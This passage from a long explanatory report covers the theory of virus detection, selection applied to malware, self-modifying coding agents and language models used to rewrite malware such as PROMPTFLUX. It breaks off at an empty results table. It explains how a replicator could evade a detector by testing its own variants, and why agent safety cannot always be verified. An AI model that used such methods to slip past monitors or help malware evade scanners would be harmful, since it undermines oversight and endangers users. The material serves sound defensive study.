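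Independent testers now judge this whole sequence. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) runs malicious files on a computer with the product installed, so that the behavioural stages can respond, and also checks for false alarms on clean files. In its *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026*, the laboratory exposed 20 products to internet threats and lowered the awards of those with high false alarm rates.

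## What theory says about perfect detection

Trident missed 3.6% of the malware in its test. Better engineering might reduce that figure, but Cohen proved that a perfect detector is impossible. Such a detector would take any program as input, always finish, and always correctly determine whether that program is a virus.

### A program that contradicts its detector

Cohen began by supposing that somebody has written a perfect detector, D. Anyone with a copy of D can then write a "contradictory virus" that contains it. When this program runs, it applies D to its own code and does the opposite of what the result implies:

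| Result from D | What the program then does | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Virus | Exits without infecting anything | Not a virus |
| Not a virus | Infects another program | Virus |

D is wrong in both cases, so it is not perfect. The argument works for any D, whether it looks for signatures or uses a method nobody has invented yet.

Suppose D's maker adds a rule that recognises the contradictory virus. The new version of D can classify this virus correctly, because the virus still contains the old version. But somebody can then build another contradictory virus around the new version. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), an earlier version of the paper, Cohen compared the situation to the old West saying that every horse can be ridden and every rider thrown.

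*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) reaches the same result without a program that examines itself. It uses the halting problem, which had already troubled the designers of emulators. Adding a file-infecting instruction to the end of any program P creates a program that infects the file only if P finishes, because otherwise it never reaches that instruction. A perfect virus detector would therefore reveal whether any given P finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

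The argument fails if P itself infects files and then runs forever, because the detector would correctly report a virus even though P never finishes. Evans avoided this problem by first changing P so that it writes only to temporary copies of files.

This version also shows why some programs are hard to classify. If P searches for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture, a detector would have to settle the conjecture to determine whether the combined program is a virus.

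Cohen used another contradiction to show that no program can always tell whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. In his proof, each version runs the proposed test on the pair. If the result is "equivalent", one version prints 1 and the other prints 0. If the result is "different", neither prints anything and they behave identically. So undoing a virus's rewriting, as Lakhotia and colleagues proposed, might work for Evol's known rules but could not work for every possible virus.

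### A virus that no detector gets right

Cohen's theorem leaves open the possibility of a perfect detector for a single virus that a company has captured and studied thoroughly. If the virus has a limited number of forms, the detector could in principle list them all. Cohen even wrote that every possible infection is detectable. Chess and White (2000) showed in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* that this is false for some viruses with unlimited forms.

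In one formal definition, a virus is a set of programs, each of which eventually produces all the others. A perfect detector for the virus returns yes for every program in the set and no for every program outside it.

Their example is a virus that contains a replaceable test. When a copy runs, it applies the test to its own code. If the result is yes, the copy exits. If not, it spreads and replaces the test in the new copy with a randomly generated program. The original's test always returns no, so the original spreads.

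Suppose a company offers a detector, C, for this virus. A randomly generated program could be any program, so one possible copy of the virus has C as its test. If C returns yes for this copy, the copy exits without spreading, so it is not part of the virus and C has produced a false positive. If C returns no, the copy spreads and C has missed it. The same argument applies to every other detector, even if the company knows every line of the virus. Chess and White also described a version that replaces the randomness with a counter, which works through all possible programs in order.

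The two theorems differ in the order of their claims:

- Cohen: for every detector, there is a virus that it gets wrong.
- Chess and White: there is a virus that every detector gets wrong.

Cohen's theorem rules out a single perfect detector for all viruses, but it would still allow each virus to have its own. Chess and White proved that some viruses have no perfect detector at all.

In practice, most copies of their virus would fail to spread, because most random programs crash or never finish. The unavoidable error could also be harmless. If C flags the copy that contains C, this is technically a false positive, but no user would object to losing a program almost identical to a virus. Chess and White saw no reason why a scanner could not detect such viruses well enough for practical purposes.

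### How long perfect detection would take

A virus of limited length can take only finitely many forms, so perfect detection is possible in principle. In 2003, Spinellis examined how long it would take and concluded that reliably identifying a mutating virus of bounded length is NP-complete.

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if it cannot quickly find one. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, because a fast method for any of them would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem.

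A standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability. Given a formula whose variables can each be true or false, is there a combination of values that makes the whole formula true? Spinellis used the example "(x or y) and not x", which has four combinations to try:

| Generation | x | y | (x or y) and not x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | false |
| 3 | false | true | true |
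| 4 | true | true | false |

Spinellis designed a virus that does this search as it reproduces. Each copy carries the formula, a counter that selects the next combination, and a record of whether any combination has worked so far. In each generation the virus tries one combination, updates the record and adds 1 to the counter. After four generations, the counter is at 4 and the record is "true".

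A program whose counter is at 4 and whose record is "true" is a descendant of the original virus only if some combination satisfies the formula. A detector that always identified descendants correctly and quickly would therefore solve satisfiability quickly, without trying every combination. A formula with 50 variables has 2^50 combinations, or about a quadrillion.

This argument shows only that reliable detection is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Calling it NP-complete also requires showing that a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, and Spinellis did not argue this separately.

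The difficulty disappears if the detector may make a few unimportant mistakes. Spinellis noted that a scanner could flag every program with this layout, whatever its counter and record contained. This takes time proportional to the program's length. The false positives would be programs that record a success for a formula that has no solution, and hardly anyone would have a legitimate use for one.

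In *Detecting Undetectable Metamorphic Viruses*, Venkatachalam and Stamp tested this difference between theory and practice by building a metamorphic engine for which, according to earlier theoretical work, reliable detection without running the program is NP-complete. Popular scanners missed the resulting viruses, but a hidden Markov model, the statistical method that Wong and Stamp had used on an earlier virus kit, detected them easily. The model only had to recognise the copies the engine actually produced, rather than the hardest cases it could produce, which were the subject of the theory.

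The difficulty of detection also depends on the rules a virus uses to rewrite itself. *Metamorphism* (Augusto, 2026) treats these rules as a grammar that generates all the virus's forms. If each rule replaces one symbol regardless of its neighbours, a fast method can recognise every form. If the replacement depends on the neighbouring symbols and never shortens the code, recognition is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. If the rules are unrestricted, no method works in every case.

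Augusto also states, without giving test results, that current products can hardly detect metamorphic viruses. However, most scanners could detect Evol, whose simple replacement rules seem closer to the easy end of Augusto's scale.

### Accepting errors and limiting programs

All these theorems concern detectors that must be right about every possible program. An antivirus company only has to do well on the programs its customers encounter, and it can also restrict what those programs do. Evans therefore argued that a problem with no general solution isn't necessarily hopeless.

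One of Evans's reasons has little practical value. The proofs assume unlimited memory, but a real computer has a finite number of possible states. A detector could in theory simulate a program until it finished or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat itself forever. However, even a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with 39,457 digits. (Evans's essay mistakenly gives 81.)

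Tolerating errors helps much more. The proofs show that a detector must be wrong about some program, but it could still be right about nearly all others. It could even avoid one kind of error completely, since a detector that flags nothing has no false positives and one that flags everything misses no viruses. A useful detector has to balance the two kinds of error, and false positives matter especially because harmless files greatly outnumber malicious ones, as in the earlier base-rate example.

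Cohen expected defenders to accept both kinds of error. They could look for events that are rare in normal use and raise an alarm when there were too many. A virus author who knew the threshold could stay below it, but the virus would then have to spread more slowly.

Defenders can also refuse to run any program that is not on an approved list. They then don't have to determine whether an unknown program is a virus, but users have to wait for new software to be approved. Franco and Gershenson (2026) point out in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that an approved interpreter (a program that carries out instructions from a file) can run an unapproved program that arrives as data. The Windows scripting tools that intruders use are interpreters.

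Cohen's own proposals focused on how information moves between users. A virus can spread throughout a system if users share information, recipients can pass it on, and their computers can run it as a program. In five experiments on a Unix system in 1983, Cohen's virus gained full control in under an hour each time, and in under 30 minutes on average. It spread through the normal sharing of programs and exploited no software flaws.

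One way to limit this is to count how many times information has passed from user to user and reject it above a set number. With a limit of one, people can accept files from a trusted colleague without trusting everyone that colleague trusts. But tracking information flow exactly is NP-complete, and a cautious approximation blocks more and more legitimate sharing over time. Cohen concluded that only complete isolation was provably safe, that it was usually unacceptable, and that sharing and protection from viruses might be incompatible.

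Evans was more optimistic about controlling programs while they run. A behaviour blocker can wait until the contradictory virus tries to infect something and then block the attempt, so it does not have to predict what the virus will do. Evans saw no theoretical barrier to a perfect monitor of this kind, if somebody could define malicious behaviour precisely enough.

That condition is hard to meet. Cohen had argued that perfect detection by behaviour is also impossible, again using the example of a compiler that counts as a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, which depends on what the user gives it. A monitor could prevent this by blocking every change to a program file, but the compiler would then be useless. As a compromise, *Formalization of malware through process calculi* (2009) describes restricted kinds of programs for which a detector can always determine whether they replicate.

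### Replicators that reason

None of these proofs depends on how intelligent the virus is. Cohen's contradictory virus, for example, runs one test and follows one rule. An AI agent also runs as a program, so the theorems apply to it in the same way, and greater intelligence does not change the result.

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) nevertheless drew a conclusion about AI in particular. They imagined a program that runs another program and harms people if and only if that program finishes. A perfect detector of harm would therefore solve the halting problem. Evans used the same argument for infection. Alfonseca and colleagues applied it to superintelligence by assuming that such a system could run any program, but an ordinary laptop can do that too, apart from limits on memory. They defined containment as stopping the system when it would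 cause harm and letting it act otherwise, so their proof does not rule out isolating the system completely, although this would mean giving up many of its benefits.

Franco and Gershenson built a version of Cohen's contradiction for AI agents. Their agent applies a proposed safety test to itself, then runs a dangerous program if the result is "safe" and a harmless one if it is "unsafe". With limits on memory and running time, a perfect test becomes possible, but the problem can still be PSPACE-complete. They also showed that two agents can be safe separately but dangerous together, for example if one runs a dangerous program only when it receives a certain number from the other. Testing each copy of a replicator on its own could miss this kind of danger. They concluded that nobody can verify the safety of every agent, not that safe agents are impossible.

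*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives a related proof that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a program that rewrites itself will keep a property it has now after its next self-modification. The proof assumes that the program can change itself without restriction. An analyst could work out what Evol's fixed rules preserve, but a replicator that devised its own changes would have no such list of rules to analyze.

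Intelligence could therefore make real cases more like the worst cases in the theorems. The contradictory virus always evades its detector because it contains a copy of that detector. A reasoning replicator with access to the detector on a machine could gain some of the same advantage by testing new versions of itself and keeping those that passed. Criminals already test their packed files against antivirus products, but a replicator might do so without human help. Defenders could make this harder by keeping part of the detector on their own servers. They could also use AI models to detect malware, which would still be wrong about some programs but might make fewer mistakes on the ones people encounter.

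## Variation, selection and open-ended adaptation

A replicator that tested new versions of itself and kept the ones that passed would be using a form of selection. In nature, selection has produced organs as complex as the eye without a designer. Polymorphic viruses had billions of variants and constantly encountered scanners, but they did not improve in this way, because copies did not pass on whatever made them successful.

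### Three conditions for natural selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form or behaviour.
2. Differences in success: some kinds of individual survive and reproduce better than others.
3. Inheritance: the offspring of successful parents tend to be successful too.

The population will change as long as all three conditions hold. Lewontin did not require genes or any other particular mechanism of inheritance. Individuals also don't have to compete for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with unlimited food will change in relative numbers if one divides faster.

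Selection can also act on things that are not alive. Lewontin described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues mixed RNA molecules with an enzyme that copies them. Occasional copying errors produced mutants. In the presence of a substance that interfered with copying, the original type doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, one original molecule would become about 1,000 in 41 minutes, and one resistant molecule about 1.5 million. Without the substance, both types doubled every minute, so the mutation was useful only when the substance was present.

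A polymorphic virus meets the first two conditions. Its decryptors vary, and a copy whose decryptor the scanner misses is more likely to survive. The three Pogue copies that F-Prot missed in Yetiser's test, for example, all had the same uncommon type of decryptor. But the virus does not meet the condition of inheritance. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, noted that inheritance requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble random members of the population. Every copy of a polymorphic virus has the same body, and the mutation engine generates each new decryptor independently of the parent's, so offspring are no more like their parents than like any other copy.

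### Inheriting a disguise

Suppose a virus has 1,000 copies, and a scanner removes 900 but fails to recognise the other 100. Each survivor then makes ten new copies. If every new copy draws its own decryptor, about 100 of the new 1,000 will escape, and the rate will stay at about 10% in every later generation. If every new copy instead keeps its parent's decryptor, all 1,000 will escape, so the scanner is useless against this virus after one generation.

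The change is more gradual if the scanner reaches only half of the copies it could recognise. If p is the share of copies with an escaping decryptor, and copies inherit their decryptors, the share in the next generation is

p′ = p / (p + ½(1 − p))

| Generation | Escaping share, not inherited | Escaping share, inherited |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 10% | 47% |
| 5 | 10% | 78% |
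| 10 | 10% | 99% |

With inheritance, the ratio of escaping to recognisable copies doubles each time, from 1:9 at the start to 1,024:9 after ten generations.

"Slow" polymorphic viruses, which rarely change their decryptor, fall in between. Suppose that only one new copy in ten gets a new decryptor, and that the scanner removes every copy it recognises. Then 90% of the next generation inherit an escaping decryptor, and a tenth of the rest draw one by luck:

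0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 91%

Selection can therefore act on a slow virus, but only among the decryptors its engine can already produce. Some metamorphic viruses may also pass on part of a disguise, because they rewrite their parent's code instead of starting from a fixed original. Simile would have passed on less than most, since its engine first removed the redundant instructions that earlier generations had added.

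An inherited decryptor helps malware evade detection only until the antivirus company updates its scanner. Lewontin's 1970 wording requires offspring to inherit their parents' success, so the spread of a decryptor that stops working after one generation would not count as natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* contrasts this with Lewontin's 1978 version, which requires only that offspring inherit the trait. The later version suits malware better, because a decryptor that escaped detection would still have become more common, even if it then lost its advantage.

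### Files that merely survive

When a scanner finds infected files and the computer's owner restores them from backups, the infected files that the scanner missed build up. The virus has not improved, although this can look like adaptation. If the scanner misses 10% of new copies and somebody moves one of the missed files to a clean computer, the scanner will still recognise 90% of that file's offspring.

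Godfrey-Smith called this kind of change culling. For example, a disease may kill one type of individual more often than another, which changes their proportions although nobody reproduces. He considered culling a part of natural selection but not enough by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Earnshaw-White's hypothetical population, whose members inherit nothing from their parents. Its composition still shifts to a stable equilibrium because some types survive better. An analyst who finds that more and more infected files escape detection therefore cannot conclude that the virus is adapting. The analyst would also need to check whether the offspring of survivors escape more often than other new copies do, because improvements cannot accumulate unless they are inherited.

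### Bistro and the corrupted macro viruses

Win95/Bistro, from October 2000, altered other programs as well as itself. A routine that ran at random replaced instructions with equivalent ones in a 480-byte stretch where the host program started, so antivirus products could no longer restore the host perfectly. Ször and Ferrie were more concerned about hosts that were themselves worms or other viruses. Such a host would work as before but have different bytes, so a scanner might not recognise it. They imagined "the ultimate virus generator", a more capable successor that would endlessly produce undetected versions of old malware with no human involved.

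An ordinary worm copies its file exactly, so it would pass on any bytes that Bistro had changed. If those changes helped it escape detection, the worm would meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, although Bistro's own disguises might last only until the next rewriting. But because Bistro only replaced instructions with equivalents, the worm would still spread by the same method, and a behavioural detector could recognise every version. Ször and Ferrie were also predicting a danger, not reporting an outbreak.

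Some macro viruses, which are small programs stored in documents, came closer to natural selection by accident. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) reported in *Darwin Inside the Machines* that an error in Microsoft Word had randomly corrupted macro viruses, creating thousands of variants. The original viruses contained instructions for handling errors, so Word often ignored the damaged parts. A damaged virus could still spread and pass on the damage as long as the one command that copied it was intact. Random damage to a non-essential part of the Windows virus CIH similarly produced a variant that most scanners missed.

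The CIH variant had a heritable difference that helped it survive, which is all Lewontin's conditions require. The evolution of an eye, by contrast, took many small improvements, each building on the last. None of the accidents Iliopoulos and colleagues described led to a second useful one.

Viruses also occasionally combined. When two macro viruses infected the same document, their macros could merge, much as two biological viruses in one cell can produce a hybrid. Spafford mentioned two strains of a Macintosh virus that together produced infections unlike either parent, but the hybrids usually could not reproduce.

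### Human authors as the source of improvement

People made nearly all the improvements that viruses acquired. By the early 1990s, some PC viruses had more than a dozen known variants. Spafford attributed these to programmers, who changed anything from two or three instructions to the way a virus replicated, often to evade antivirus products.

Programmers modify viruses on purpose, whereas mutations in nature are usually random. Godfrey-Smith argued that natural selection can also act on directed variation. Biologists have no theoretical need to separate natural from artificial selection. Lewontin's conditions allow for cultural inheritance, and virus writers inherited each other's work through published source code. A virus family and its writers can therefore evolve as a single system, in which the writers supply the variation and both they and antivirus companies select among the variants.

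Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, described the whole history of malware as ecological succession, in which one community of species gives way to another, as when shrubs and then trees take over an abandoned field. Smith attributed the succession of malware types to outside changes in computing, competition between malicious programs, and coevolution with antivirus software.

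Copies already in circulation don't benefit from this process, because the improvements appear only in versions that someone releases later. If the authors lose interest, the family stops adapting, even if its copies keep spreading for years.

### Were viruses alive?

Spafford compared computer viruses with nine properties that researchers had associated with life and found that viruses fit several of them well. They store a description of themselves, interact with their surroundings, keep working on different machines and increase in number. One virus, DenZuk, searched for copies of another, Brain, and overwrote them.

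Computer viruses failed the test of metabolism, because a computer uses the same energy whether it runs a virus or a game. Spafford also doubted that they really reproduce, since the computer does the copying. If that counted as self-reproduction, the blueprints for a photocopier would also reproduce themselves when somebody built the machine and used it to copy them. This objection seems too strict, because a biological virus also depends on a cell's machinery to copy it.

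The failure of viruses to evolve was more serious. For Spafford, evolution meant a change in function or attributes, while polymorphic viruses changed their structure at random and kept the same function. A programmer had designed even the pattern of those changes. Spafford thought somebody could in principle write a virus that evolved, but it would be far larger than most host programs and probably larger than the operating system. It might then run on too few computers to evolve. Spafford concluded that viruses were not alive, and that nobody could make them so without drastically changing the definition of life.

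Iliopoulos and colleagues agreed that existing viruses did not evolve but thought that future ones could. They distinguished "cryptic variation", which changes only a virus's appearance, from functional variation, which changes what it does. Even the best metamorphic viruses had only cryptic variation, so one rule about a virus's behaviour could stop all its variants. They also argued that without functional variation there could be no differences in reproductive success. This is true against a behavioural detector, but signature scanners missed some disguises more often than others, so variants that behaved identically could still differ in reproductive success.

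### Why random changes break programs

Machine code is too brittle for a virus to gain functional variation through random changes. According to Iliopoulos and colleagues, it tolerates only a fraction of a percent of such changes, while the simple languages designed for artificial-life experiments tolerate between several percent and several tens of percent. They put the ideal share of neutral changes, which neither help nor harm, at 10 to 40%. Neutral changes keep a line of descent going until a useful change occurs.

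Suppose that each change has the same independent chance of leaving the program working. The chance of surviving three changes in a row is then

at 0.5% each: 0.005³ ≈ 1 in 8 million

at 30% each: 0.3³ ≈ 1 in 37

Iliopoulos and colleagues therefore expected evolving malware to vary in larger units, by picking up whole working functions already present on the computer. This also responded to Spafford's point about size, since the virus would not have to contain all the code it might later use.

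They believed time would not be an obstacle. A laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on citrate, an adaptation that needed many mutations. A virus that reproduced once a minute would reach that number in 22 days. However, selection would work only if enough of those generations encountered a scanner, and a virus that copied itself every minute would be easy to notice.

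When Iliopoulos and colleagues wrote, no self-evolving malware had appeared apart from failed attempts such as the Zellome virus. They predicted that such malware would quickly make behavioural detection ineffective. The good results of behavioural rules in the Trident study do not refute this prediction, because humans presumably wrote the malware in that test. Iliopoulos and colleagues were also unsure how dangerous self-evolving malware would be. It might mostly evolve into harmless forms, as biological viruses often do, and its variants might still share a feature that a detector could use, though nobody could predict which feature.

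### Defining open-endedness

Adaptation can also reach a limit. If a slow virus has 96 possible decryptors, selection could at most favor the best of them. Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing new things, but they disagree about what this means.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, based their definition on an observer who watches a system's products appear one by one and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products, and let E stand for the average. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

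- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some later product T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

An open-ended system always has something harder to predict still to come, but seeing more of its earlier products always helps an observer predict later ones. A television showing random static is not open-ended. Each picture is different, but once the observer has learned that the dots are random, later pictures are no harder to predict than the next one. A television that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of picture is not open-ended either, because seeing the earlier kinds doesn't help the observer predict the next.

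A mutation engine resembles the static. An engine that makes ninety random two-way choices can produce about 10²⁷ decryptors, so it will not run out in practice. Even an observer who understands the engine completely lacks 90 bits of information about the next decryptor, but the observer lacks the same 90 bits about the millionth. Because later decryptors are no harder to predict than earlier ones, the engine stops producing novelty in this sense once the observer understands it.

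Hughes and colleagues also allowed for systems that are open-ended only for a time. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, kept acquiring surprising skills for about a month before novelty began to level off. POET evolved agents together with the terrains they had to cross, and its novelty would level off once the agents could cross every terrain it could generate. In both cases, the environment was too limited to keep producing new problems.

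### Objections to the definition

Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) points out this subjectivity but adopts the definition anyway. Hughes and colleagues also accepted the subjectivity. A series of aircraft designs might be incomprehensible to a mouse, instructive to an engineering student and familiar to an alien with far more knowledge. Only the student would find the series open-ended.

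A more serious objection is that a system can produce learnable novelties without getting better at anything. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) had already raised this objection to earlier measures of novelty, citing an agent that solves an endless series of mazes as its memory grows but never learns to do anything else. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) proposed measuring useful information instead, meaning how much an agent must know about its environment to achieve a given average reward. They called an environment open-ended if some agent can keep increasing this information at a steady rate.

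Zhu and Van Roy proved that no environment with a fixed, finite list of actions requires open-ended adaptation. Choosing the best of eight actions takes at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, however long the agent has been learning. They studied simple, idealised decision problems, but the limit also fits malware that picks from a built-in list of eight ways to spread. Once it has learned which one works best on each network, it has nothing left to learn. They also constructed an environment that does require open-ended adaptation, in which an agent can combine any number of elements from an infinite supply and must find out which are worth including.

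Others doubt that any definition of this kind will work. *TerraLingua* (2026) notes that most definitions require researchers to decide in advance which kinds of change to measure, while an open-ended system may change in ways nobody anticipated. According to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), Stepney and Hickinbotham wanted researchers to study the mechanisms behind open-endedness instead of just trying to quantify it. Hughes and colleagues explicitly disagreed and considered measurement possible and important.

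*Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) places novelty on a three-level scale. An exploratory novelty fits the existing description of a system, an expansive one requires a new description built from familiar concepts, and a transformational one introduces a new concept. A new decryptor from a known engine is an exploratory novelty, but the engine does not achieve exploratory open-endedness, because that requires novelties that are also adaptive.

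### Programs that evolved in a simulated computer

Tom Ray's Tierra, from the early 1990s, was one of the first experiments in which programs mutated and copied themselves without human help. The programs occupied the memory of a simulated computer and competed for processor time. They met all three of Lewontin's conditions, since their code varied, they passed the changes on, and some variants left more copies than others. Some evolved into parasites that exploited other programs. Tierra had no measure of success beyond reproduction, whereas a later system, Avida, also rewarded programs for carrying out logical operations.

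Such experiments did not keep producing innovations the way life has. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) concluded that artificial-life models in general had not yet achieved the open-endedness of biological evolution, and that researchers did not understand its mechanisms well enough to engineer it.

Hughes and colleagues (2024) did not consider the language models of the time open-ended either, because the models had learned from fixed datasets. But they expected that combining these models with evolutionary search could change this, since a model can suggest sensible changes to a program, while random mutation would usually break it. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tried such a combination on Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make each other crash. Some warriors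 copy themselves around the memory, and others scatter instructions that stop any program that runs them.

The researchers generated variation by asking GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to write new warriors or improve existing ones, and used simulated battles for selection. Each step of a battle is worth a fixed number of points, which the surviving warriors share. If two warriors fight and one crashes halfway through, the winner gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. The researchers sorted warriors by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best of each kind. This preserved unusual designs that might lead to better ones later. Keeping only the single best warrior gave worse results.

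The researchers first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written opponents. Without evolution, the model's warriors beat an average of only 1.7% of these opponents. After evolution, 96.3% of the opponents had at least one evolved warrior that could beat or tie them. But a typical evolved warrior could beat or tie only 27.9% of them, because it had specialised in its own opponent.

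In the main experiment, every new warrior had to fight all the previous winners. Across 96 separate runs, the warriors also got better at fighting human-written programs they had never faced. Warriors that fought the longest histories of past winners formed 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three warriors beats the next, than warriors that fought only the latest winner.

The warriors' behaviour, measured by how well they did against different opponents, changed less as the rounds went on and became more alike across separate runs. The slowdown within a run was partly built in, because the newest opponent is one of two in the second round but one of ten in the tenth, so the task changes less each time. Kumar and colleagues had not expected the separate runs to converge. The convergence was weak and appeared only in statistics over many runs.

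The warriors' code stayed about as varied between runs as it had been at the start, even as their performance became more similar. If malware evolved in the same way, a signature for one lineage would be of little use against another, while behavioural detection might detect both.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

GPT-4.1 mini suggested changes to the warriors but did not change itself, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine is a program that modifies itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

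The Darwin Gödel Machine started with one simple coding agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each step, the system picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent examined its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to a copy of its own code. The system then tested the new agent on programming problems and kept it if it could still edit code. The offspring inherited the rest of its parent's code, so improvements could accumulate.

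After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added more precise editing tools and begun attempting a problem several times and choosing the best solution. These changes also helped with models the agents had not used during the run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5%.

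Two comparisons show that continued improvement depended on the agents becoming better programmers and on an archive of earlier agents. When the original agent made all the changes and never became a better programmer, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder. The archive let the system return to older agents or continue from a new agent that scored worse than its parent. The best agent's ancestry included two such temporary declines.

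The full system kept improving over its 80 steps, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether a longer run would level off. One run took about two weeks. The researchers ran the agents in isolation, and unlike the programs in Tierra, the agents did not compete to copy themselves. The underlying language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed.

Other self-modifying systems differ on some of these points. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to develop based on whole lines of descent. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, rather than from one generation to the next.

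## Language models used to rewrite malware

A mutation engine can make only the kinds of changes its author programmed into it. A language model can take a program, or just a description of one, and write a new version with different instructions, a different structure or even a different algorithm. Malware authors and researchers have tried using language models to rewrite malware without changing its task. This goes beyond scripted variation, but it is adaptation only if the changes respond to what happens to the malware, such as detection by a scanner.

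### PROMPTFLUX and its dependence on Gemini

In June 2025, Google's security researchers found a Windows script that periodically prompted the language model Gemini for new versions of the script's code that would help it evade antivirus software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) named it PROMPTFLUX. One version prompted Gemini to rewrite the entire script every hour. PROMPTFLUX ran a decoy installer to hide its activity, and it tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, which makes it a replicator. Unlike the Apparition virus, it needed no compiler on the victim's machine, because Windows can run such a script directly from its source code.

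PROMPTFLUX was unfinished. Its author had disabled the function that would have replaced its code with new code from Gemini, and limited how often the script could contact Gemini. Google saw no evidence that the script could break into a computer or a network. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), the author kept uploading new versions to VirusTotal, probably to see whether antivirus engines detected them. So a person was still testing the variants and deciding what to change.

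As in server-side polymorphism, the engine ran on a server, but this server belonged to Google. PROMPTFLUX needed a key to use Gemini and carried one in its code. Google disabled the assets connected with the malware, so any copy that relied on them could no longer obtain new code. Google's team had found the malware by searching VirusTotal for uploaded code that contacted Gemini.

An attacker can get another API key. Google has reported a black market in stolen keys, and the operators of PROMPTSPY, Android malware that lets Gemini choose some of its actions, can send new keys to installed copies. But a copy that needs a new key has to stay in contact with its operator, and defenders can try to block that connection too.

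Whenever Gemini rewrote the hourly version of PROMPTFLUX, the new script had to keep the decoy installer, the key, and the code that requested the next rewrite. A variant needed the key and the request code to produce further variants. A rewritten script might have stored these three invariants in a different form. Whoever asks a model to rewrite a program has to specify what must stay the same, and defenders can look for those parts.

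### Google's findings in 2026

Google's reports of February and May 2026 mention PROMPTFLUX only as an earlier experiment. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a related program called HONESTCUE. It requests the source code of one component from Gemini, then compiles and runs it in memory, but it doesn't rewrite itself. A scanner that checks only files on disk would miss this component, which always downloads and starts another malicious program. One VirusTotal account had submitted all the samples, and Google thought a single person or small group was probably still testing the idea. Google had seen no "revolutionary paradigm shifts" from such experiments.

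The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also described a simpler use of language models in real attacks. CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two programs that attackers with suspected links to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations, both contain a lot of harmless code that a language model apparently wrote as camouflage. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. The 1260 virus used idle instructions for a similar purpose in 1990. In CANFAIL, the model included comments marking certain blocks of code as unused, which helped Google's analysts recognise them as filler. Google did not report that either program changes its own code.

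### Variants that no longer work

A classical engine's output has to work every time, because nobody is there to repair a copy that fails. *LLMalMorph* (Akil, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a language model could meet this requirement. The researchers used Codestral, a 2024 model with 22 billion parameters, to modify ten Windows malware programs with public source code. The model rewrote one routine at a time, following one of six general strategies, such as making the code more efficient or splitting it into smaller pieces. The researchers recompiled the program after each change and counted the result as a new variant. The 618 variants were not independent, since most included changes made in earlier ones.

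The researchers submitted each variant to VirusTotal three times and calculated its detection rate, the average share of antivirus engines that flagged it. They also checked whether variants with a lower detection rate than the original still behaved the same way as the original. The table gives the results for seven of the ten programs.

| Program | Lines of code | Detection rate, original | Average detection rate, variants | Less-detected variants that still worked |
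|---|---|---|---|---|
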